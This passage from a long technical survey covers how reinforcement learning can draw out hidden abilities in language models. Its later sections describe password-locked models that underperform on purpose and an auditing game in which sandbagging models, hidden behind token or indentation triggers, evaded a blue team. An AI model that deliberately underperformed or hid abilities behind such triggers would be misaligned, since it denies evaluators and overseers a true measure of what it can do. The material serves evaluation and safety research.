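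Low entropy also slows the learning that might reverse it. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average squared norm of the gradient of log π with respect to the logits is 1 − Σ pᵢ². With two options, this is 0.5 if they are equally likely and about 0.02 if one has a probability of 99%. The model can still learn a lot from a rollout in which it takes the rare option, but such rollouts hardly ever occur.

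*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. It also finds that the limit on each update, the use of older rollouts and the diversity of the training data affect entropy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a policy becomes so random that noise obscures the learning signal. In its experiments, raising the upper limit on updates prevented entropy collapse, but performance still stalled later.

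Entropy also falls when a model is learning a task well, so a drop doesn't prove there is a problem. Stable entropy doesn't show that the model will keep using a particular tool, because the choice to call it may be one token among thousands, and the probability of that token can fall to zero with almost no effect on average entropy.

Entropy also misses reasoning that varies in wording but ignores the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. To detect it, they take the reasoning a model wrote for one problem and calculate the probability the model assigns to that text after each problem in the batch. If the reasoning responds to its own problem, the text should usually be most probable after that problem. With 64 problems, a random guess would pick the right one 1.6% of the time. Across runs, measures of this kind correlated with task success at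 up to +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation is moderate, but the measure also fell before success did, which makes it useful as a warning.

Groups with nearly identical rewards appear to cause template collapse. In these groups, the reward gradient almost vanishes, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus keep changing the weights in the same way whatever the problem. When *RAGEN-2* filtered out such groups, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO improved from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban, and its average over four tasks rose by 6.9 points. Results got slightly worse for a few other combinations of task and algorithm. In FrozenLake, the benefit disappeared when at least 80% of transitions were random, because differences in reward then mostly reflected luck.

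Filtering out groups with low reward variance can remove the rare behaviour an evaluator is looking for. A group with one success in eight attempts has less than half the reward variance of a group with four, so a strict filter may discard the first successes of a new strategy. The evaluator should exempt groups that contain the behaviour.

### Tools that the model keeps using but uses worse

In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), researchers used a multi-turn version of GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with code. The model kept calling its tool at about the same rate, but a growing share of the calls failed to run. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without the tool.

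In one study, failed rollouts contained more tool use, largely because the model tended to call the tool again after an error. Suppose four rollouts succeed with a reward of 1, each with two turns and one 40-token tool call, and four fail with a reward of 0, each with four turns and three such calls. If GRPO counts each rollout's reward once per turn, the mean reward is 8/24, or one third. Each of the 160 tool tokens in successful rollouts then gets an advantage of +2/3, and each of the 480 in failed rollouts gets −1/3. These advantages add up to about −53, so training discourages tool calls overall.

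Longer rollouts also carried more weight because the algorithm averaged over tokens. This turned the net credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of the batches examined. The fix raises the advantage of tool tokens until their average is no longer negative, compares tool-using and direct answers to the same problem, and trains the model to imitate earlier tool calls from successful rollouts. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.6 points for this model and 4.6 points for a smaller one.

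Comparing rollouts that use the tool with rollouts that don't, on the same problem, is useful even to an evaluator who doesn't adopt the repair. It removes the distortion caused when a model uses the tool mostly on hard problems. It is noisy, though, if only one or two rollouts in a group use the tool.

A sudden drop in the score can have a more trivial cause. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tasks that require several tools, and its reward fell abruptly to almost nothing. Its outputs had shrunk to a marker that opens a tool call followed by one that ends the message, because training had made both markers far too likely. The model did relatively well with a different prompt format, so the researchers concluded that it had kept much of its underlying ability.

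Fine-tuning on examples of tool use before reinforcement learning kept this model stable. A second model still collapsed occasionally, but only after reaching a much higher score. Alternating the two kinds of training improved stability but worsened results on unfamiliar formats and content. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that an evaluator should track the share of outputs that the software can't interpret, and retest the model in another format before concluding that a collapse means lost ability.

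### Greedy choice in simple decisions

Language models can explore too little even when the task depends on it. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and has to balance trying new ones against repeating the best so far. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models with ten options and 50 turns. The model with 2 billion parameters tried only 40% of the options on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. They rarely tried anything new after the first ten turns.

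The largest model often failed to choose the right option even after working out which one it was. The researchers asked it to apply UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options with a high average reward or few trials. The model correctly identified the option to choose 87% of the time. When it did, it chose that option in only 21% of cases and the best option it had already tried in 58%.

After 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the smallest model tried a smaller share of the options than before training, but after 30,000 updates the share was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. An extra reward of 1 each time it tried a new option increased the share from 50% to 70%.

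Two further experiments showed that the models could choose well. The largest model nearly matched UCB when a script made it try every option once, and the smallest matched UCB after imitating examples of the algorithm's play. These models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages probably don't apply to frontier models. But researchers can still test frontier models as Schmied and colleagues did, by supplying the missing exploration and checking whether the poor performance goes away.

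### Five conditions for correcting a habit

Brown, Kirch and colleagues, in a post on the forum LessWrong, set out five conditions that reinforcement learning must meet to correct a behaviour directly. They had in mind models that deliberately resist training, but they stress that any of the conditions can fail through ordinary flaws in the set-up, with no strategic effort by the model. An evaluator can therefore use them as a checklist without assuming anything about the model's intentions. Here they are for the repair agent that starts editing at once instead of building a test harness:

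| Condition | How it can fail by accident | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training includes tasks where the habit matters | Every program is small enough for quick edits | Share of tasks where a harness would help |
| The model sometimes departs from the habit | No rollout contains a harness | Rate of harness building |
| The departure raises the reward | The first harnesses have bugs | Success with and without a harness on the same task |
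| The higher reward changes the policy | Few groups are mixed, or the KL penalty is too strong | Share of mixed groups and size of the updates |
| The change carries over to other tasks | The model builds harnesses only for programs it trained on | Harness building on new programs |

The third condition needs care because the same agent can get different results from the same starting point. Zhang recommends repeating identical restarts to measure how much the results vary by chance. If identical restarts differ by ten points, an apparent five-point gain from a harness is weak evidence that the harness helps.

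### Finding out why a curve is flat

A flat curve may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it hasn't explored enough, or that the set-up is broken. The score looks the same in each case, and so do the group rewards if all the rollouts fail.

The evaluator should test the set-up first, since that takes the least effort. A known correct solution should get full marks when run through the same software and grader as the model's rollouts. The evaluator can then train with the same code on an easier version of the task that the model already solves about 20% of the time. If the score doesn't rise there either, the original flat curve isn't evidence about the model's ability.

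To test whether poor exploration is the cause, the evaluator can repeat training on the original task with the same number of rollouts, but guide half of them by starting the model with the behaviour already under way. For example, the model might have to complete an open tool call or an empty harness file. The supplied text should commit the model to the behaviour without showing it how to do it well. The evaluator leaves this text out of the weight updates and compares guided rollouts only with one another, so that training doesn't discourage tool use when quick edits earn more reward. After training, the evaluator tests the model without guidance.

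| Easier task | Guided run | Likeliest reason for the flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | Not informative yet | Broken set-up |
| Improvement | Improvement | Poor exploration |
| Improvement | No improvement | Inability within this budget |

In the example with the simulation tool, a model that started at 5% skill needed on the order of 100,000 updates to get through the dip. If guidance makes half the rollouts begin with the tool, skill passes the break-even point of 44% in about 50 updates, according to the same idealised calculation. Ordinary training would then reinforce the choice of tool without further guidance.

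If the model does well with guidance but still avoids the tool without guidance, the evaluator should continue with ordinary training before giving the final test. If a guided run fails, the evaluator should repeat it with a different random seed, because single runs near the threshold are unreliable.

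## Widening the search: demonstrations, hints, bonuses and longer runs

If a model learns a behaviour when guided but not otherwise, the evaluator has to widen the search. There are seven common ways to do this. An evaluator would normally try them in roughly this order, starting with the ones that take little preparation or computing time:

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | What the evaluator has to supply |
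|---|---|---|
| A few demonstrations | The model never tries the action, or handles it badly | Good solutions |
| An instruction naming a strategy | The model never tries the action | A list of plausible strategies |
| Starting from partial solutions | Success takes too many correct steps in a row | A correct solution to each task |
| Easier tasks first | Every rollout on the real task fails | Easier tasks that need the same skill |
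| A reward for novelty | The model settles too early on a familiar approach | A measure of what counts as new |
| A reward for the best of several attempts | Training drives out rare successes | Several rollouts per task |
| A longer run | The model is learning, but slowly | Computing time |

None of these helps if the payoff arrives after the episode ends.

### Demonstrations and instructions

Imitating a few good solutions makes the model more likely to try a behaviour and better at following it up. In the simulation tool example, starting with more skill did more to keep the model from neglecting the tool than starting with more willingness to try it. Demonstrations should therefore show the tool used well from start to finish, including recovery from errors.

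Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to decide which demonstrations to collect. They sampled 256 answers to each mathematics problem and picked 20 problems per round: ten that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it narrowly failed to solve within 256. They trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to these problems, then trained it with GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points higher than before training across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

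Imitation can also narrow the search. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained for several epochs on human-written solutions memorised them and then explored little. When they stopped the imitation early, the model could not write reliably in its own style or the humans'. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool. After the agent imitated 200 expert transcripts, the number of different search sequences in its 64 attempts at a question fell from 40 to about 15, and it solved four fewer of 100 two-step questions. An evaluator should measure pass@k again after imitation and, if it has fallen, use fewer examples or epochs.

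An instruction such as "build a test harness before you edit anything" can make a rare choice nearly certain without changing the weights. This gives the model practice, though it doesn't supply the skill. In the idealised tool example, skill would reach the break-even point in about 27 updates if the model always followed the instruction, compared with about 50 when half the rollouts are guided.

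The evaluator can list about ten strategies and prompt the model to use each one in its own groups of rollouts, so that the strategies don't compete. Once the model's skill has improved, the evaluator removes the instruction from a growing share of prompts, so that the model doesn't learn to use the strategy only when told to. The main weakness is that the list can include only strategies the evaluator has thought of.

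### Starting partway through a solution

Some tasks take so many correct steps that a model may never succeed even if it knows which strategy to use. If it has to make 20 choices and has a 50% chance of getting each one right, as in the earlier table, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the rollout starts 15 steps into a correct solution, only five choices remain and the success rate is one in 32. About 22% of groups of eight rollouts then contain a success, so training can begin.

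Suppose practice raises the model's reliability on those last five choices to 95% each. The evaluator moves the start back by five steps, trains again, and repeats this until rollouts start from the beginning:

| Rollout starts after step | Practised choices (95% each) | Unpractised choices (50% each) | Success rate before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 41 |
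| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 53 |
| 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 in 69 |

By the end, the model completes the whole task in about 36% of attempts, and it never had to learn from a success rate below one in 69.

Moving the start back in smaller steps would keep the success rate higher. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn best from problems they solve about half the time. Its method automatically adjusts the length of the supplied opening during training and, like the guided runs described earlier, leaves that text out of the weight updates.

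The same approach can help when training undervalues an action. If rollouts start with a working harness in place, the model practises using it, so building one becomes more worthwhile. Starting rollouts at many points also brings training closer to meeting the convergence theorem's condition that rollouts can begin from any situation.

Qu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model partial solutions to mathematics problems it had failed 128 times in a row. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human solution from which the model could succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of prompts with and without the opening. It learned to solve more of the hard problems without help, and its single-attempt success rate on competition benchmarks rose from 48% to as much as 58%.

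They explain the transfer by saying that the opening takes the model to a position from which it can learn to finish, and that afterwards the model only has to find its own way to a similar position. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. The model then did better on problems with an opening but worse on problems without one, which suggests that going back over the opening helps the model connect it to the original problem.

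The main difficulty is obtaining correct solutions. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) finds that a fairly small set is enough, and that training with uninformative openings does no worse than ordinary on-policy training. But for some dangerous-capability tasks, nobody may have a solution, or the evaluator may not want to write one down.

### Easier tasks first

When no solution to the hard task is available, easier tasks can supply the first successes, but only if they exercise the same skill. *RL Grokking Recipe* shows this with DELTA, its set of artificial programming tasks. Some of these are based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The target task was to accept robots whose tape contained a given sequence of colours. A model that first practised recognising repeated patterns mastered this task, but one that practised reading the colours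 as binary numbers did not, although the two practice tasks were about equally hard.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can even slow learning. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems and 256 that it already solved about 30% of the time. It improved on the hard problems faster at first than when it trained on them alone, but levelled off lower. The researchers attribute this to ray interference, which Schaul and colleagues described as a tendency to learn one thing at a time. In a smaller experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, the easy problem helped slightly when it was closely related and slowed learning considerably when it was unrelated.

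It is probably safer to train on the easier tasks in separate stages, as in the DELTA experiment, and to check after each stage whether pass@k on the real task has risen.

### Rewarding novelty

An evaluator who has no solutions or suitable easier tasks can reward the model for doing something new. The classic evidence comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before opening the first door. Random play almost never gets that far. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, scored zero in 2015. In 2018, PPO averaged about 2,500 points by itself and about 8,200 with a novelty bonus called Random Network Distillation. An average human player scores about 4,750. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 the following year.

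Random Network Distillation trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens, and the agent receives the prediction error as a bonus. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores from there. It then uses its best games to train a policy, which starts near the end of a game and then from earlier and earlier points, as in the example with 20 choices.

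A novelty bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar, which can leave a search unfinished. Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *MADE*, tested this with an agent that chooses between two long corridors, each with a reward at the end. Every correct step carries a small penalty, so giving up looks best in the short run, much as skipping the test harness does. An agent that finds one reward may also never go back to explore the other corridor. Zhang and colleagues make the bonus depend on recent visits as well as total visits:

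bonus ∝ 1/√(N · B)

where N is how often the agent has ever taken an action in a situation and B is how often it has done so recently. If N is 100, the bonus is ten times larger when only one of those visits was recent than when all of them were. In the corridor test, this worked better than a bonus based on total visits alone with all three learning algorithms they tried. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal and colleagues also found problems on which Random Network Distillation didn't reliably find the best policy.

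Novelty is harder to define for a language model, because almost every text it writes is new. Rewarding randomness doesn't seem to work. When Qu and colleagues added an entropy bonus, the model's choices became uncontrollably random and it solved no more of the hard problems than it did without the bonus. Zhai and colleagues gave their agent a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that hadn't yet turned up in the batch. This agent solved four two-step questions that the untrained model had failed, but failed three that the untrained model had solved. An agent trained without the bonus gained five and lost one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the bonus helped.

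A bonus for using a particular tool also has to be large enough. In the tool example with 5% starting skill, the tool route earns 0.045 on average and the direct answer earns 0.4. Any bonus below 0.355 would slow the decline in tool use at first but not stop it.

Theory gives some reason to keep looking for better exploration methods. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues prove that imitating the best of a model's own responses requires good coverage, whereas a form of reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work without it. But their reward is the model's own confidence in a response, so the result may not apply to tasks with an outside grader.

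### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Another option is to give a group of *k* rollouts a reward of 1 if at least one succeeds. The expected reward is then pass@k instead of the average success rate. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the benefit of a small increase in *p* is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 when *p* is 1% and about 0.06 when *p* is 50%, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

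This protects rare successes but doesn't produce the first one. Qu and colleagues found that larger values of *k* gave worse results on the problems that their model had failed 128 times.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues had more success with a related method in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). It gives by far the most weight to problems that the model failed in all eight rollouts, and makes those failed answers less likely. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The two results are compatible because eight failures are much weaker evidence than 128 that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. The method also makes single attempts somewhat less reliable than GRPO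 does. On another benchmark, OlympiadBench, its single-attempt success rate was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

### Training longer

Extending the run takes no preparation but can use the most computing time. It makes sense if the behaviour still turns up in rollouts and is becoming more successful.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the untrained model failed all 128 attempts at every problem in the task with the colour sequences, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 updates, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct, but this stage gave later training a starting point. When the researchers switched to rewarding only fully correct programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then jumped to nearly 100%. At 48 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem,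 those 450 updates used about 346,000 rollouts. An evaluator with a budget of 100,000 rollouts would have stopped less than a third of the way through them.

On a harder Manufactoria task, even training with partial credit never produced a correct program. More training can also do harm. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its single-attempt success rate on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The evaluator should therefore test versions saved during training as well as the final one.

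### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

These remedies can achieve more if reinforcement learning can add to what a model is able to do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods mostly make existing successes more frequent. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems outside its training set show the pattern:

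| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On two of these problems, the researchers also measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that it already tended to write answers like them. Yue and colleagues suggest that answers very different from a model's typical output are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps the model close to what it already does. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

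With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right numerical answer. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard.

The loss in pass@256 was small early in training and depended on the algorithm. Across six algorithms compared on the same mathematics problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% after training, compared with 69.1% before. Three of the six scored slightly above the starting model.

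One reply is that most training runs are too short. ProRL, a training recipe published in 2025, uses many more updates and a broad mix of tasks, and regularly resets the reference model. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL steadily extended what the model could solve on some hard programming tasks and some tasks unlike its training data, but levelled off on others.

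DELTA is the clearest counterexample to the view that training only makes existing successes more frequent. Its model went from no successes in 128 attempts per problem to solving nearly every test problem. But no successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 problems shows only that the average success rate was probably below about one in 4,000. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so whether an ability counts as "new" depends on how many attempts the model was given.

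### Counting gains and losses

Training can produce new successes even when pass@256 falls, because losses can outnumber them. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that a model had failed 256 times before training. The model began solving some of them early in the run, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also found more losses than gains with GRPO. *What Broke & Why* found no gains with 64 attempts per problem, so its team cancelled a longer run. They note that they didn't test a recipe like ProRL. Zhai and colleagues, however, found more gains than losses on questions that took two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first.

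| Comparison with the starting model | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 30 AIME problems | 0 | 4 |
| *What Broke & Why*, 30 problems | 0 | 1 |
| *Flat-RLVR*, several benchmarks | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Zhai and colleagues, 100 two-step questions | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues argue that agents differ from models that answer in one go, because an agent can combine several steps in ways that resampling a single answer can't. Their numbers are too small to establish this. Results before and after training differed on only six questions, split five to one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had no effect. Their comparison with an agent trained by imitation on the same problems gives stronger evidence. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating agent missed, and the imitating agent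 solved only one that the other missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Luck can produce apparent gains and losses even without any training. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of its attempts has about a 54% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If the evaluator tests the same model twice this way, the problem has about a 25% chance of looking newly solved the second time and a 25% chance of looking lost. The evaluator therefore needs to run two separate tests on the starting model to see how many changes to expect from luck alone.

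Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the same measurement. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@256 on school mathematics rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training, which would be a gain in ability by Yue and colleagues' standard. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training only made the model favour its best existing solutions. They base this partly on their finding that the model's internal representation of reasoning mistakes had barely changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training. The starting model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. This is good evidence about where gains on easy problems come from, but weak evidence about problems the starting model never solves.

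Evaluators may learn more from the gap between pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts, than from the dispute over whether training adds new abilities. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the trained model solved 28% of the problems in one attempt, while the untrained model solved 69% within 256. An attacker who can check answers automatically can use all 256 attempts, so evaluators should measure both rates before and after training.

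### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Cai and colleagues' teacher may have given the models a new ability instead of bringing out one they already had. A partial solution that contains the key idea could do the same. In either case, the evaluator would overstate what the model could already do. But if the developer plans to release the weights, an ability that takes 20 examples to teach is also a risk, and the evaluator should report how much help the model needed.

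A useful check is how much the help narrows the search. An instruction that picks one of 16 well-known strategies teaches very little, since an attacker could try them all with at most 16 times as many attempts. But a worked solution to a hard problem may contain a step that no realistic number of attempts would find.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) uses tasks whose solutions can all be listed, and finds families of solutions that a model stopped using during training. It then gives the model just enough of an opening to start one of these solutions, without showing it what to do next. If the model can finish, it has kept the ability to carry out the solution and lost only the tendency to start it.

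Tests on held-out tasks show whether the model has learned more than the answers it was given. These tasks should need the same skill as the training tasks but share no solutions with them, and the model should get no help. *RL Grokking Recipe* ran such a test with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on basic versions, the model solved 50–75% of slightly harder ones but fewer than 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, up from almost none. It almost never solved problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball's motion repeats exactly.

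Success on held-out tasks shows that a skill is general, but the model could still have learned it from the help it received, because skills learned that way can also carry over to new problems. To check, the evaluator needs a control model of similar general ability that should lack the skill, perhaps because its developer removed the relevant texts from its training data. Both models get the same demonstrations, hints and number of rollouts, then take the same held-out test.

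Suppose both models start at 5%, and after training the model under evaluation reaches 60% and the control reaches 20%. Training taught the control about 15 points, so most of the evaluated model's 55-point gain probably came from something it already had. If both reach 60%, the training is enough to teach the skill, so the result is no evidence that the evaluated model had it beforehand.

The comparison depends on how closely the two models match, since a weaker control might score low simply because it learns more slowly. The evaluator can check for this by training both models on an unrelated skill that neither has and comparing how quickly they improve.

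## Testing the method on models with a known hidden ability

An evaluator who trains a real model can't compare its final score with its true ability, because nobody knows what that ability is. A *password-locked model* gets round this. Researchers train it to perform well only when a password is in the prompt, so they can measure its hidden ability at any time by adding the password. They then apply an elicitation method without the password and calculate how much of the gap the method closes:

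recovery = (score after elicitation − score before) / (score with password − score before)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 70% with it and 60% after training, then training has recovered 80% of the gap. If a method fails this test, a low score from it is poor evidence that some other model lacks an ability. Passing the test proves less, since a lock that researchers added deliberately may be easier to undo than whatever limits a real model.

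### Locking an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues built each locked model from a capable model and a weak one. They fine-tuned the capable model to give good solutions when the prompt began and ended with the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and to imitate the weak model otherwise. Most prompts without the password contained a decoy, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model wouldn't respond to any odd sentence as if it were the password.

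| Task | Problems | Capable model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

The researchers used separate sets of problems for locking, elicitation and testing. Before using the weak model, they fine-tuned it to imitate good solutions, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. The locked model's visible behaviour was therefore a poor imitation of its hidden behaviour, which helped when they later trained it on rewards.

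### Demonstrations

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one subject often unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password.

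The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their level with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from evaluations like the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the task of explaining mistakes, even the reference explanations left the locked models far below their level with the password. The hidden ability on that task came partly from training on rewards, which had taken the model beyond what it could learn from those explanations.

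As a control, the locked models were trained on the weak model's own solutions, which do not demonstrate the hidden ability. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so almost any training can slightly weaken such a lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but evaluators who use locked models should run the same control.

Locks may also be harder to remove if the model learns them during its original training. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, these models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired the lock through fine-tuning.

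### Rewards without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues then gave the locked models only a score of 1 or 0 for each answer. They had trouble getting PPO to work and relied mainly on two simpler methods.

In *expert iteration*, the model writes one solution to each of 640 problems. The researchers keep the 64 highest-scoring solutions, breaking ties at random, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. They repeat this 50 times, which takes 32,000 solutions. In *iterated DPO* (direct preference optimization), the model writes two solutions to each of 1,100 problems. Where one is right and the other wrong, training makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. The researchers run 12 rounds.

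Both methods depend heavily on how often the locked model initially succeeds. At a success rate of 10%, expert iteration has about 64 correct solutions per round, just enough to fill its training set. At 1% it has about six, so the model mostly trains on its own incorrect solutions. Iterated DPO would have about 198 usable pairs per round at 10% and 22 at 1%.

The results fit this calculation. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and explaining mistakes. They did worse in mathematics when the visible behaviour came from Pythia-1B, which is so bad at it that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

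The researchers also locked some models to produce words from a fixed random distribution when the password was absent. Reinforcement learning generally failed on these models because the random text contained no successes to reinforce. The models still had the ability, and demonstrations unlocked it almost as efficiently as before. This is the clearest case in the literature of reward-only training failing to elicit an ability that researchers know a model has.

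Reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps when Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned a locked model on a few solutions of middling quality. This worked best when they stopped fine-tuning earlier than they would have based on the model's test scores, perhaps because longer imitation made the model's attempts less varied and so left less for reinforcement learning to explore.

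Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real models may explore less than their locked models. A locked model's visible policy is at least an attempt to imitate the hidden one, which gives training some useful behaviour to reinforce, and a real model may not provide this. They also say their results are less informative about innocent failures of elicitation than about deliberate underperformance, because good answers may be less prominent among an ordinary model's likely outputs.

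### The auditing game

AISI and partners at Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested elicitation on larger models and on agents. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, hid abilities. Cedar, made from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama on most tasks unless the prompt began with three tokens that the original training had never used. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, and its password was the indentation of the list of available tools. It did badly with the usual four spaces and better with two. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not hide abilities, but the red team gave them misleading features. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple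 sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a large one.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. This time it correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak, which it had correctly suspected before. It finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

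In this second phase, the blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew, using a single transcript of a stronger model solving one problem from the test. Cedar's scores jumped, which gave it away. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a capture-the-flag transcript, but the researchers did so after the game. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Before | After one demonstration | With password |
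|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, graduate-level science | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Cedar, capture the flag | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Oak, capture the flag | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (honest), graduate-level science | 55% | 65% | no password |
| Baobab (honest), tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | no password |
| Maple (honest), tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | no password |

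One correct demonstration raised both sandbagging models to at least their scores with the password. Oak's result is 277% by the recovery formula, so the password score was clearly not the limit of what Oak could do. The red team's fine-tuning had done some damage, since the original Llama scored 56% on these challenges and Oak scored only 41% with its password. Anyone running a test like this should also measure the model before locking it. Taylor and colleagues kept whichever saved version scored best on the evaluation, which inflates the results a little.

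The honest models improved too, sometimes by as much as the sandbagging ones. A large gain after training is therefore good evidence that the earlier score was too low but poor evidence of sandbagging. This is a serious problem for an auditor looking for deception, but matters less to an evaluator who only wants the highest score. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it.

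Training on other tasks didn't reliably recover hidden abilities. A demonstration from the science test raised Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 percentage points, but Oak, whose only hidden ability was capture-the-flag, gained almost nothing from demonstrations of other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. Evaluators without demonstrations of the dangerous task therefore can't count on demonstrations of a safer one.

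The game involved one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. Both sandbagging models in the final came from the same original model, and every task had a clearly correct answer. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. All the elicitation training was supervised, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

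### Steering and noise

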